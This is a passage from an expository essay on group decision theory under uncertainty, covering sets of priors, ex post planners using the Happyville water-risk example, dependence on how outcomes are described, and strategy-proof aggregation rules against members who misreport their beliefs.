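*Extending Bayesian Theory to Cooperative Groups* (Seidenfeld, 2012) presents an argument, developed with Kadane and Schervish, for giving a team a set of priors even when each member has a single prior and all share the same goals. The team should reject any option that all its members would reject, but it may fail to do so if it averages their probabilities.

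In Seidenfeld's example, two experts choose a drug for a patient who may have an allergy. Treatment 1 works if the patient is not allergic, and treatment 2 works if the patient is. Under treatment 3, the experts give up 0.01 to check the weather in China, then use the second drug if it is, say, sunny and the first if it is not. Both experts think the weather has nothing to do with the allergy.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Average |
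|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of allergy | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Chance of sun | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Treatment 3 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

A team that averages the experts' probabilities chooses treatment 3, which neither expert would choose. The Pareto principle allows this choice because no single alternative is better in both experts' opinion. For the same reason, Bewley's rule cannot exclude treatment 3. Maxmin selects it because its worst case is the best of the three.

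Seidenfeld's rule instead accepts an option if it is the best available under at least one prior in the set. The team's set is the union of the experts' sets, which here contains just their two priors. Treatments 1 and 2 are acceptable, and treatment 3 is not. The set must exclude averages of the two priors, because treatment 3 is the best option under the equal average and would become acceptable. In Bewley's pairwise comparisons, adding averages would make no difference, because an option that is better under two priors is also better under any average of them.

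Whether treatment 3 is absurd depends on what the weather shows about the experts. The averaged team treats sunshine as evidence of an allergy because expert 2 predicted both, just as Critch's machine shifts weight to whoever predicted the colour of a cake. If skill at forecasting Chinese weather indicated skill at diagnosis, giving up 0.01 to learn who was right could be sensible. If it doesn't, the team should keep the experts' shared view that the weather is irrelevant, as it does with the two-member set.

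Seidenfeld reports that any two different prior sets lead to different choices in some decision problem, so a team's choices could in principle reveal its set. The own-belief weighted sum, by contrast, is compatible with any probabilities.

A clinical trial that Kadane described in 1996 used this approach to compare two drugs, verapamil and nitroprusside, for controlling blood pressure during open-heart surgery. The researchers elicited the opinions of five experts about sixteen types of patient and updated those opinions as results came in. When all five updated opinions favoured the same drug for a patient, the patient received it. When they were divided, both drugs were acceptable, and the researchers chose the one that would make the trial more informative. This let them experiment without giving anyone a drug that all the experts considered inferior.

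The doctors all wanted the same thing for their patients. When values also differ, giving the group a set of probabilities does not escape the impossibility theorems. If Ann puts the probability of a flood at 0.8 and Bob puts it at 0.2, a group that uses both probabilities as its priors and weights their utilities equally still chooses the coin, even though Ann and Bob both prefer the river act.

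### Indecision, caution and changes of plan

The belief-neutral ranking leaves some pairs of options unranked. A researcher can respond to such indecision by running an experiment, but a council still has to decide about its barrier. *Robust Social Planning* attributes the gaps to the requirement that one option be better than the other under every probability distribution in the convex hull of the members' beliefs. A smaller set of priors leaves fewer gaps, but the common-taste principle does not determine how small the set should be.

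Danan and his coauthors suggest completing the ranking by giving each act the value

V(f) = α(f) × lowest expected utility + (1 − α(f)) × highest expected utility,

where α(f), between 0 and 1, is the degree of caution the group applies to that act. They prove that any transitive and suitably continuous completion has this form. Setting α to 1 everywhere gives maxmin, and letting it vary can reproduce the choices of a group with a single prior. For the barrier and the set [0.1, 0.9], doing nothing is worth between −9 and −1. With the same α for every act, the council builds if α is above ¼. Nothing in the members' preferences over acts they can all compare determines this number, so the group has to settle how cautious to be, just as it has to settle the weights.

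Full caution can give one frightened member a lot of power. Suppose 99 councillors put the chance of a flood between 0.1 and 0.2, and one thinks it could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. All of them accept the costs given above. A maxmin council that uses the convex hull builds the barrier, because the worst case of doing nothing is −9, although 99 members put it at −2. A maxmin council that uses the overlap, [0.1, 0.2], doesn't build. A council that follows Crès and his coauthors and weights everyone equally doesn't build either, because it values doing nothing at 0.99 × (−2) + 0.01 × (−9) = −2.07, which is better than the −3 from building.

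New information can also make a group with a set of priors less certain, whatever the information turns out to be. Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied this effect, called *dilation*, in 1993. Suppose a council's set of probabilities for a river flood is [0.1, 0.9], and a ticket pays 1 if a fair coin lands heads and the river floods, or if it lands tails and the river does not flood. Before the toss, the ticket has a 0.5 probability of paying under every prior. After heads, it pays only if the river floods, and after tails, only if it does not. Either way, once the council updates each prior, the ticket's probability of paying ranges from 0.1 to 0.9.

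A maxmin council would buy this ticket for 0.40 before the toss and sell it for 0.20 afterwards, losing 0.20 for certain. If it foresaw the sale, it would pay up to 0.30 not to see the coin. A council that uses Bewley's rule can avoid this loss. After the toss it has no preference between the ticket and 0.20, so it can keep the ticket as planned, provided it treats the plan as a reason to do so.

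## Letting the planner use its own probabilities

A council with a set of priors may be unable to decide about its barrier, or its answer may depend on how cautious it chooses to be. It can avoid both problems by adopting a single probability of its own. In the *ex post* approach, the members determine how good each outcome is, and a planner, such as a minister, a regulator or the council itself, judges how likely it is. The Pareto principle applies only to outcomes, so the planner need not follow a preference the members share between two acts.

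The economist Peter Hammond argued for this approach in the early 1980s. In *Interview of Peter J. Hammond* (Mongin 2019), he traced the idea to a footnote in Peter Diamond's 1967 paper on the stock market. Diamond had followed the ex ante approach but noted that the alternative could be interesting. In 1973, Ross Starr studied when markets could reach an ex post efficient allocation even though traders held different probabilities. In *Ex-ante and ex-post welfare optimality under uncertainty* (1981), Hammond set out to extend some of Starr's results to a more general setting with many periods.

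### From outcomes to a ranking of acts

Suppose the planner satisfies Savage's axioms and so has one probability function p₀ and one utility function u₀. If two outcomes are equally good for every member, the ex post Pareto principle requires the planner to value them equally. If one is better for somebody and worse for nobody, the planner must value it more. The planner's utility for an outcome x therefore depends only on the members' utilities for x and rises with each of them:

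u₀(x) = F(u₁(x), …, uₙ(x)).

The planner ranks acts by the expected value of this utility,

V(f) = Σₛ p₀(s) F(u₁(f(s)), …, uₙ(f(s))).

This ranking is Bayesian. In the banana example, the planner uses the same odds of a flood in both Ann's and Bob's columns of the table, so the table has rank one for any weights.

F need not be a sum. A planner who cares about equality could add up the square roots of the members' utilities instead. If the planner also respects unanimous preferences between lotteries with known odds, Harsanyi's theorem makes F a weighted sum, and Hammond's own version was utilitarian. With weights aᵢ, the planner goes against a unanimous preference for f over g whenever

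Σᵢ aᵢ E₀[uᵢ(f) − uᵢ(g)] < 0,

where E₀ is the expected value under the planner's probabilities. This cannot happen if f is better for everyone in every state. It does happen with the cake bet, where a planner who weights Ann and Bob equally prefers an even split whatever the chance of a red tint.

The planner can also override a person when nobody else in the group disagrees with them. Suppose Ann gives a flood a probability of 0.8 and the planner gives it 0.5. Ann can have a banana if the river floods, or a banana if a spinner lands on red, which has a probability of 0.6. Bob gets nothing either way and doesn't mind which bet she gets. Ann prefers the flood bet, but the planner prefers the spinner for her.

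In return, nobody loses influence by predicting badly. New evidence changes the planner's probabilities but not the weights on the members' utilities. Under the own-belief weighted sum, it shifts weight to the members who expected what happened. Mongin and Pivato (2019), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, describe conflicting intuitions about such shifts. Good predictors may deserve a reward for having prepared sensibly, while poor predictors may need compensation because they did not. A third view rejects both, holding that questions of social ethics should not depend on whose beliefs turned out to be correct.

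### Happyville

The standard test case for planners who disagree with the public is a hypothetical town called Happyville. In *Trouble in Happyville*, Portney (1992) supposes that residents would each pay $1,000 a year to purify their drinking water, for a total annual benefit of $1,000,000, but that the world's best risk assessors do not share their fears.

Suppose Happyville has a thousand residents, who all believe that untreated water gives each of them a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in any year. The town's Director of Environmental Protection puts the chance at 1 in 1,000,000. Everyone values preventing a death at $5 million, and cleaning the water costs $1 million a year, or $1,000 per resident.

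| | Risk per resident | Expected deaths per year | Annual value of cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | $5,000,000 |
| Director | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 | $5,000 |

Every resident would pay the $1,000, but a Director who follows the ex post approach does not clean the water. Cleaning is worthwhile only if the risk is above 1 in 5,000.

The residents have the same beliefs and the same reasons, so their agreement is not spurious. They agree on all the probabilities, so the restricted Pareto principle applies. Their agreement also passes the tests for bets, because everyone would gain under a belief they actually share. The objections to the duel and the cake bet therefore don't justify overruling the town. The justification would have to be that the Director knows more about the water.

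### When people act on their own beliefs

A Director who is certain that the citizens are wrong still has to predict what they will do. Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Regulation in Happyville*, compare a *populist* Director, who maximizes welfare using the citizens' beliefs, with a *paternalistic* one, who uses the Director's own. The populist cleans the water because the citizens are afraid of it. The paternalist may clean it too, because regulation changes what the citizens do.

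For example, suppose residents can buy bottled water to avoid the tap water, and will trust the tap water once the town has cleaned the supply. Given their estimate of the risk, each would pay up to $5,000 a year for bottles.

| Annual cost of bottles per resident | What residents do if the town does not clean | Populist Director | Paternalistic Director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $1,000 | Buy bottles | Does not clean | Does not clean |
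| $1,000 to $5,000 | Buy bottles | Cleans | Cleans |
| Above $5,000 | Drink from the tap | Cleans | Does not clean |

If bottles cost $1,500, residents spend $1.5 million a year to avoid a danger that the paternalist considers tiny. Cleaning the water for $1 million stops this waste. In this example, the two Directors disagree only when bottles are so expensive that residents keep drinking water they fear. The paternalist would rather publish the evidence and save the whole cost, but that works only if residents believe it.

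*Regulating an agent with different beliefs* finds that, in many situations, the best policy depends on how far people's beliefs are from the regulator's, regardless of whether they overestimate or underestimate the risk. For example, suppose a regulator can open a riverside path at a cost of 17 per user. A user who makes n visits a year gets a benefit of 10n − n²/2, before subtracting the risk. The regulator thinks the risk costs 4 per visit, so six visits are best and leave a net benefit of 18. A user who puts the risk at 2 makes eight visits, and one who puts it at 6 makes four. By the regulator's figures, both get a net benefit of 16, which is less than the 17 it costs to open the path for each of them.

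### Where the planner's probabilities come from

Savage's axioms ensure that the planner has a probability function but do not determine which one. Hammond told Mongin that the ex post approach could also use the members' probabilities, combined directly instead of through their expected utilities. This leaves open how to combine them, and the choice of method can decide the outcome. Suppose the Director gives the residents' figure and the experts' figure equal weight. Linear averaging gives a risk of about 1 in 2,000, which makes cleaning worth $2.5 million. Geometric averaging, which Hammond recommended to a colleague around 1970 because it commutes with updating, gives about 1 in 32,000, which makes cleaning worth only $158,000.

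Howard Raiffa argued that a decision-maker should use other people's opinions to form their own judgement. According to Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse's chapter in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (edited by Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark, 2008), Raiffa would adopt points on which the experts agree unless these are "compensating aggregates of disagreements". He suggested that members of a group should likewise see themselves as a panel advising an imaginary higher authority, the organization itself. He assumed that the decision-maker need not worry about the organization's morale or survival, which a real council cannot ignore.

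Sometimes the planner does not need exact probabilities. In a 2008 talk, Hammond considered people who disagree about how common an insurable loss is but agree that the risks are *exchangeable*. For example, a thousand homeowners might disagree about how many houses will burn down but agree that any ten houses are as likely to burn as any other ten. Hammond showed that ex post efficiency still requires them to pool their risks fully.

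Mongin and Pivato think a theory can benefit from not tying the planner's probabilities to the members'. Averaging the members' probabilities can give the wrong answer when members have private information, as in the urn example. Defenders of averaging could reply that it is meant for priors, the beliefs formed before anyone has such information. Mongin and Pivato answer that it is partly a convention which beliefs count as priors, and that the probabilities relevant to public decisions usually already reflect some information. They concede that leaving the planner free only avoids requiring a wrong answer and does not solve the problem.

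### Separating agreed odds from disputed ones

A planner can still follow the members where they all accept the odds. Mongin and Pivato divide each state into a disputed part s and an agreed part o. For the council, s might be whether the river floods, and o whether a pump fails, since everyone accepts the manufacturer's tested failure rates. The planner must follow unanimous preferences about pumps given that the river floods, or given that it does not. If all the councillors think two small pumps would be better than one large one in a flood, the planner must agree. But the planner need not follow them on whether to buy pumps at all, since that depends on the disputed chance of a flood.

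Suppose the members and the planner all maximize expected utility and regard the two parts of the state as independent. The planner then ranks acts by

V(f) = Σₛ p₀(s) Σₒ q(o) Σᵢ aᵢuᵢ(f(s,o)),

where q gives the agreed odds, p₀ gives the planner's own odds for disputed matters, and every aᵢ is positive. Member i uses the same q, but may have different odds pᵢ(s) for the disputed part.

Mongin and Pivato derive the shared q instead of assuming it. Given a flood, the only uncertainty left is whether the pumps fail, and the planner must respect every unanimous preference about that, as the full Pareto principle requires. Each member in their model cares only about their own payoff, so by the impossibility theorem the planner can respect all those preferences only if everyone has the same odds of pump failure. The compromise cannot also require the planner to follow every unanimous preference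 about disputed matters, because by the same reasoning all the members would then need to share the planner's p₀.

They call o objective and s subjective, but the only difference is whether people assign the same probabilities. This makes the approach hard to apply in Happyville, where the residents all agree about the risk from the water. If the Director treated that risk as objective, the theorem would force the Director to accept 1 in 1,000. The Director can keep a different figure only by classing the risk as subjective, which the theorem permits even when every member has the same belief. Pivato and Tchouante's almost-objective events don't require this choice, since their probabilities hardly depend on anyone's beliefs, but they provide no information about the risk from the water.

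### How outcomes are described

The ex post approach depends on separating uncertainty, which the planner judges, from outcomes, which the members value. Hild, Jeffrey and Risse show that moving the boundary between the two can reverse the planner's decision even when no member's preferences change. Hild finds a similar problem with Levi's hypothetical members.

In one example, two diners must decide together whether to order an unspecified dessert. Going without has a utility of 0 for both. The planner averages their probabilities and adds their utilities.

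| | Chocolate ice cream | Vanilla ice cream | Pie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's probability | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/4 |
| Bob's probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Average probability | 5/16 | 3/16 | 1/2 |
| Ann's utility | 68 | −100 | 16 |
| Bob's utility | −136 | 320 | −32 |
| Total utility | −68 | 220 | −16 |

By their own probabilities, Ann values dessert at 8 and Bob values it at 4. The planner's decision depends on which outcomes the planner lists:

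- If the only outcomes are "dessert" and "no dessert", dessert is worth 8 + 4 = 12, and the planner orders it.
- If the planner distinguishes ice cream from pie, ice cream is worth −16 to Ann and 16 to Bob, for a total of 0. Pie has a total of −16. Each has an average probability of one half, so dessert is worth −8, and the planner refuses it.
- If the planner also distinguishes the two flavours, dessert is worth (5/16)(−68) + (3/16)(220) + (1/2)(−16) = 12, and the planner orders it again.

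Hild, Jeffrey and Risse prove that for some sets of beliefs and values, such reversals can continue forever. Giving the planner independent probabilities does not prevent them. A planner who happened to give ice cream and pie an even chance would reverse in the same way between the first two descriptions.

The reversals happen because Ann's −16 for ice cream already includes her beliefs about the flavour. When the planner lists the flavours separately, the planner's beliefs replace hers. If dessert is ice cream, the planner thinks it has a 5/8 chance of being chocolate, which makes ice cream worth 5 to Ann and 35 to Bob instead of −16 and 16. Their total rises by 40. Ice cream has a probability of one half, so the value of dessert rises by 20, from −8 to 12.

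The Director in Happyville also has to choose how to describe the outcomes. If the outcomes are simply "clean water" and "untreated water", each resident values the difference at $5,000, and the Director cleans the supply. If the outcomes include whether anyone dies, the Director uses his or her own probability and does not clean the supply.

One solution is to describe outcomes so fully that they contain no uncertainty. John Broome, in another chapter of the same book, defines an outcome as a complete history of the world and applies the Pareto principle to histories. The reversals then stop, but we can't know which outcome an act has produced until history ends. Hild, Jeffrey and Risse accept this solution in principle but consider it beyond human powers, and they conclude that ex post aggregation "looks like a pipe dream".

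This conclusion seems too strong. Dividing an outcome further changes the result only to the extent that the planner and the members disagree about what it will lead to. A planner can therefore stop once the remaining disagreements are too small to change which option ranks higher. In Happyville, once the list includes deaths, cleaning costs 200 times what it is worth by the Director's figures, and the residents and the Director have no other obvious disagreement that could reverse this. The problem is harder for policies with distant effects, such as Mongin's bridge, where nobody can list the consequences that might matter most.

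Hild and Risse also argue that if every outcome is itself an uncertain prospect, the ex post Pareto principle is an arbitrary part of the ex ante one. Mongin and Pivato find the argument troubling, but reply that it favours the ex ante approach if the only alternative is a purely ex post one, and may also favour a compromise between the two.

### Paternalism and the planner's own mistakes

The Director overrules a thousand people about a risk to their own lives. Mongin's argument from reasons cannot justify this, because it does not let a group add opinions of its own.

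One reply is that few societies let people decide everything for themselves. Mongin quotes the economist Paul Samuelson, who noted in 1947 that even sane adults are not allowed to eat and drink whatever they think best. But this does not show when governments should overrule people. Who pays matters more. If residents want to spend their own money on cleaner water, the Director can think it a waste and still let them. Portney then imagines a lawsuit against whoever contaminated the water, and asks whether someone who accepted $1,000,000 as the annual benefit of purification would also award $1,000,000 a year in damages. It is much harder to justify making other people pay for a danger that the best evidence does not support.

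The planner may also mistake a value for a belief. A resident who would pay $5,000 a year might believe that the risk is 1 in 1,000 and value avoiding death at $5 million. The same resident might instead believe that the risk is 1 in 1,000,000 and value avoiding death at $5 billion, or have a modest fear of dying and a strong dislike of having someone else's chemicals in the water. The ex post approach lets the Director correct the belief but not the dislike. *The Perception and Excessive Valuation of Small, Publicized Drinking Water Risks* reports a survey about traces of a herbicide and prescription drugs in water, and bisphenol A from plastic bottles. People who believed they faced high risks would pay more to reduce them, but even people unsure whether they were exposed would pay inordinately large amounts. The amount people would pay is therefore a poor guide to the probabilities they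 have in mind.

Planners make mistakes too. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) observes that economists have commonly assumed that a planner knows enough to work out the best action. A Director who doubts this can treat the residents' belief as evidence. If there is a chance c that their figure is correct and otherwise the experts' figure is, cleaning the water is worthwhile when

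c × 0.001 + (1 − c) × 0.000001 > 0.0002,

which holds if c is above about 20%. A Director who is 75% confident in the experts should therefore clean the water, without giving the residents' wishes any weight as wishes. How high c should be depends on where the residents' belief came from. A thousand people who have all read the same newspaper article provide little more evidence than one.

A Director who wants to respect the residents' opinion as well as learn from it could use a set of probabilities. Under the restricted condition in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, this set must include the belief that all the residents share. The Director could add the experts' figure to it but could not conclude that leaving the water untreated is at least as good as cleaning it. With both figures in the set, Bewley's rule ranks neither option above the other.

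## Misreporting beliefs to steer the decision

A Director who wants to learn from Happyville's residents has to ask them how dangerous they think the water is. If somebody else will pay for the cleaning, a resident who merely dislikes the taste has a reason to claim to think the water is very dangerous. The other methods of forming a group preference have the same weakness, because they start from the members' beliefs and values, which a group usually knows only from what its members report. A rule is *strategy-proof* if no member can ever gain by misreporting beliefs or utilities, whatever the others report.

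### Exaggeration under averaging

Suppose a project gives everyone a payoff of 1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. The council goes ahead if the average of its members' reported probabilities of success is at least 0.5. Ann believes the probability is 0.6, so her expected payoff from the project is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Bob reports 0.3. If Ann is honest, the average is 0.45 and the council rejects the project. If she reports 0.7, the average is 0.5 and the project goes ahead.

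If Bob really believes 0.3, he expects to lose 0.4 from the project, so he has at least as much reason to lower his figure as Ann has to raise hers. He says 0.2, she says 0.8, and this can continue until Ann says 1 and Bob says 0. The average is then 0.5, and the project goes ahead only because the council's rule favours projects in a tie. Averaging was supposed to take account of how confident each member is, but now it only counts who is for and against, as a vote would. Ann and Bob both want the project to make money, so differences in belief alone can cause the problem.

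Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, show that a group can avoid this incentive to misreport by using the median, the middle report when all are listed in order. If a third councillor reports 0.45, the median of 0.3, 0.45 and 0.6 is 0.45. Ann can't raise it by reporting more than 0.6, and reporting less than 0.45 would lower it. In 1907, Francis Galton described a competition in which about 800 visitors to an agricultural fair guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. No visitor could have moved the median closer to their own estimate by giving a false one.

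The median achieves this by discarding most of the information about how confident members say they are. If two councillors say 0.45 and the third says 0.99, the median is 0.45 and the council rejects the project, although the average is 0.63. With an odd number of members, the median is at least 0.5 exactly when a majority of the reports are, so deciding by the median is also a majority vote.

The median also fails when a group needs several probabilities that have to fit together. Suppose three councillors forecast the winter:

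| | Dry | Mild flood | Severe flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| First councillor | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Second councillor | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Third councillor | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The medians add up to 1.1. The council could divide each of them by 1.1, which gives a dry winter a probability of about 0.45, but the first councillor can then manipulate the result. If this councillor reports 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the median for a mild flood falls to 0.2 and the medians add up to 1. The council's probability for a dry winter then rises to 0.5, closer to the councillor's real opinion of 0.6.

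Dietrich and List prove that no other method avoids this entirely. Their theorem applies whenever three or more judgements constrain one another, as the probabilities of three kinds of winter do. It covers methods that accept any consistent set of reports, always produce consistent results, treat all members alike and are neutral when the group divides between two opinions. With any such method, some member can sometimes pull one of the group's judgements towards their own by misreporting. Whether members do so depends on how much they know about the other reports and how much they care about telling the truth.

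### A false forecast about the cake

Under a policy that shifts weight toward the better predictor, a member who gives a false forecast risks losing influence but can still benefit, as the cake example shows. The robot starts with equal weights, Ann gives a red tint a probability of 0.9, and Bob's real probability for red is now 0.3. A whole cake is still worth 30 to each and half a cake 20. The table shows the weighted sum for each option, using Bob's reported forecast.

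| Bob's report for red | Tint | Ann gets the cake | They split it | Bob gets the cake | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (honest) | Red | 27 | 24 | 9 | Ann gets it |
| 0.3 (honest) | Green | 3 | 16 | 21 | Bob gets it |
| 0.5 (false) | Red | 27 | 28 | 15 | They split it |
| 0.5 (false) | Green | 3 | 12 | 15 | Bob gets it |

If Bob is honest, he gets the cake only if it looks green, which is worth 0.7 × 30 = 21 to him. If he says 0.5, he gets half of a red cake and all of a green one, which is worth 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 30 = 27. Any report between 0.45 and 0.8 has the same effect. Ann's expectation falls from 27 to 0.9 × 20 = 18, which is less than she would get from always splitting the cake.

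The lie loses Bob some influence on average, because by his own beliefs an honest report would maximize the expected logarithm of his weight relative to Ann's. But it gets him more cake. With an honest report, he would have more than enough weight to win a green cake, so he can give up some of his weight in that case in exchange for enough weight to get half of a red one.

The result is still Pareto optimal for Ann's and Bob's real beliefs, so someone who checks only for Pareto optimality would not notice the lie. The lie has the same effect as secretly renegotiating the starting weights, because honest members would have got the same policy if Bob had started with between 1.5 and 6 times Ann's weight.

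Bob can still gain by misreporting when the robot can cut the cake anywhere, rather than choosing from a short list of options. If both members have logarithmic utility, he does best by reporting about 0.58. His prospects are then worth as much to him as a guaranteed 65% of the cake, compared with 60% if he is honest.

Lying can also eliminate the bet that made the policy attractive. In the original example, Bob's real probability for red was 0.1 and each member expected 27. Bob could raise his own expectation to 29 by reporting 0.5, and Ann could do the same. If both report 0.5, the robot splits the cake whatever its color, and each gets 20. As long as the robot splits the cake whenever it is indifferent, neither can do better by changing only their own report.

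Members can misreport their values too. Suppose Bob has said 0.5 and Ann, who still says 0.9, claims that half a cake is worth only 18 to her. Splitting a red cake then scores 0.9 × 18 + 0.5 × 20 = 26.2, which is less than the 27 for giving it all to her, so she gets the whole cake.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* mentions two other ways to cheat. Ann might exaggerate how well she could do without an agreement, so that Bob agrees to give her more weight, or she might distort her beliefs to make the machine's decisions seem more important to her than they are.

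### What a strategy-proof rule can look like

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if a rule can select three or more options and members may rank them in any order, only a dictatorship is strategy-proof. Their theorem does not cover members who maximize expected utility, because such members cannot rank acts in any order. *Strategyproof Choice of Acts* (Bahel and Sprumont, 2017) notes that with two states and three outcomes, there are 362,880 ways to rank the nine acts without ties, but only 96 of them fit expected utility. Since members have fewer possible misreports, more rules might be strategy-proof.

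Bahel and Sprumont (2020), in *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts*, characterize all the rules that are both strategy-proof and *unanimous*, meaning that they select an act whenever every member likes it best. When there are at least three outcomes and every act is feasible, such a rule must choose some member's favourite outcome in each state. It can favour different members in different states, and which member it favours can depend on the reported beliefs but not on how much anyone values the outcomes.

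Compromises therefore disappear. In an example from the 2017 version, Ann values outcomes a, b and c at 1, 0.99 and 0, and Bob values them at 0, 0.99 and 1. Outcome b is nearly perfect for both, but no strategy-proof and unanimous rule can choose it in any state. Likewise, no such rule could ever split Ann and Bob's cake, because each likes a whole cake best. Ann's false claim about half a cake suggests why. A rule that chooses a compromise when the members rate it highly enough gives each of them a reason to rate it lower. (A robot that always split the cake would be strategy-proof, but it would do so even if both members wanted Ann to have it all.)

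### How beliefs can decide who gets which states

The rules that remain can still use the members' beliefs in two ways, each of which involves a pair of members.

In the first, one member chooses from a fixed list of events. Suppose Ann must say whether a dry winter, a mild flood or a severe flood is most likely. The council then adopts her favourite plan for that kind of winter and Bob's favourite plan for the other two. Ann has no reason to lie. Bob's plan can't be better for her than her own favourite, so she wants hers to apply in the event she thinks most likely.

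In the second, two members exchange events if both want to. Suppose that by default Ann decides what happens to a green cake and Bob decides what happens to a red one. They swap if Ann says red is more likely than green and Bob says the opposite. When Ann's probability for red is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.3, they swap. Ann then gets the cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green, so they expect 27 and 21, the same as if they had reported honestly to the robot that shifts weights. But here Bob can't gain by lying. If he claims that red is more likely, they don't swap, and he gets the cake only if it is red, which is worth 0.3 × 30 = 9 to him.

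But if Ann gives red a probability of 0.6 and Bob gives it 0.4, they also swap, and each expects 0.6 × 30 = 18, although both would rather have half a cake for certain. Bahel and Sprumont show that every strategy-proof rule of this kind sometimes selects an act when all the members would prefer another. Still, any rule that assigns the states to members in advance, without asking what they believe, is Pareto-dominated by some rule that lets them swap.

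A group with more than two members can divide the states into blocks and assign each block to a pair, or to one member outright. It cannot let one member's choice determine what several others get. Suppose Ann names the most likely of three states and decides the outcome there, while Bob and a third member, Chloe, get the other two states according to a fixed rota:

| Ann names | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
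|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | Ann | Bob | Chloe |
| State 2 | Chloe | Ann | Bob |
| State 3 | Bob | Chloe | Ann |

Ann and Bob have the same favourite outcome. Ann values that outcome at 1 and Chloe's favourite at 0. She gives the three states probabilities of 0.52, 0.12 and 0.36. If she truthfully names state 1, she or Bob decides in states 1 and 2, so her expected value is 0.64. If she names state 3 instead, she or Bob decides in states 1 and 3, and her expected value rises to 0.88.

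Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem implies a belief dictator even when everyone is honest, because it requires Pareto optimality and keeps beliefs separate from values. Bahel and Sprumont give up Pareto optimality, which lets several members influence the decision, but the outcome in each state is still a single member's favourite.

### Treating all members alike

These rules fit poorly with a council whose members are supposed to be equals, because somebody must decide in advance who belongs to which pair. Bahel (2024), in *Anonymous and Strategy-Proof Voting under Subjective Expected Utility Preferences*, reports that no strategy-proof and unanimous rule treats all members alike. He therefore uses a weaker form of unanimity, under which the group must select an act that everyone likes best if the act's outcome in each state is one that the rule can sometimes produce in that state.

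With this change, equal treatment becomes possible, but the rule can choose between at most two outcomes in any given state. In one of Bahel's examples, ten friends are planning a day out at either the beach or an amusement park, and their choice can depend on whether it is sunny or cloudy. If at least seven prefer the beach, they go there whatever the weather, and if at most three do, they always go to the park. If four, five or six do, all ten vote on whether to go to the beach when it is sunny and the park when it is cloudy, or the reverse. They choose the beach for cloudy weather only if at least six vote for that.

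Beliefs count here, since each friend wants their preferred activity in the weather they consider more likely. But even if all ten would rather go skydiving when it is sunny, the rule cannot select skydiving, because it is not one of the two outcomes allowed. Somebody has to choose those two outcomes beforehand, and that person may have more influence than any voter.

The difficulty remains even when members share a goal. In *Strategy-proof Choice under Monotonic Additive Preferences* (Bahel and Sprumont, 2020), members can agree about what counts as success and disagree only about which state will occur. Suppose a health committee orders a vaccine against a virus with five strains, but nobody knows which strain will spread. The vaccine can cover two of the first three strains and one of the last two. A strategy-proof rule could let one member choose the pair and let a majority choose between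 the last two strains. The theorem shows that all strategy-proof rules have this structure. One member alone must make any choice that has three or more alternatives and does not divide into smaller independent choices. If the committee instead chose the pair by averaging its members' probabilities, a member could sometimes gain by misreporting, even though everyone wants the vaccine to work.

### Results from 2026

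A strategy-proof rule helps only if members realize that they cannot gain by lying. In 2017, the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter test for this. A procedure is *obviously strategy-proof* if, whenever a member has to act, the worst result that could follow from honesty is at least as good as the best that could follow from lying. Panda and Pramanik (2026), in *Obviously Strategy-proof Choice of Social Acts*, show that dictatorship is the only kind of rule that passes this test among the unanimous rules that Bahel and Sprumont found.

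Even a very simple rule fails. Suppose Ann decides how to divide a red cake and Bob decides how to divide a green one. Ann speaks first and gives red a probability of 0.6. If she honestly asks for the whole red cake, she expects at worst 0.6 × 30 = 18, when Bob keeps the whole green cake. If she asks for only half, she expects at best 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 30 = 24, when Bob gives her the whole green cake. Honesty is still her best choice because asking for less cannot make Bob more generous, but to see this she has to compare her options for each of Bob's possible answers. Bob has the same problem if he speaks first. The result therefore matters most for groups whose members are unlikely to work this out or to trust someone who explains it to them.

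*Strategy-proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan, 2026) studies groups that draw up a shortlist from which someone will later make the final choice. The members have beliefs about which candidate would win in the end, and the rule for drawing up the shortlist may involve chance.

If all members treat everyone on a shortlist as equally likely to win, a group can draw two members at random, with fixed probabilities, and shortlist the favourite of each. The draw can pick the same member twice, which gives a shortlist of one. With at least four candidates, or with at most three members, every strategy-proof and unanimous rule takes this form. With exactly three candidates and four or more members, some other rules are also strategy-proof and unanimous.

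If the members can have unequal beliefs about the final stage, shortlisting two favourites is no longer strategy-proof. Suppose Ann values candidates x, y and z at 10, 0 and 9, and thinks their chances of winning are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 if all three are on the list. Bob's favourite is y. If Ann names x, she expects 10 × 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 2 from the final choice between x and y. If she names z, she expects 9 × 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4) = 5. The only strategy-proof and unanimous rules are *random dictatorships*, which draw one member with fixed probabilities and select that member's favourite. The members' beliefs about the final stage make no difference under these rules.

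### Paying members for accuracy

Instead of looking for a rule that leaves no room for gain, a group can pay its members to be honest. Suppose the council's project is a pump business that succeeds exactly when the river floods. Everyone will then learn whether it would have succeeded, even if the council rejects it. The council can charge Ann a penalty of k times the square of her error, where the error is 1 − r if the river floods and r if it does not, and r is her report. If she believes the probability is p, her expected penalty is

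k[p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²] = k[p(1 − p) + (r − p)²].

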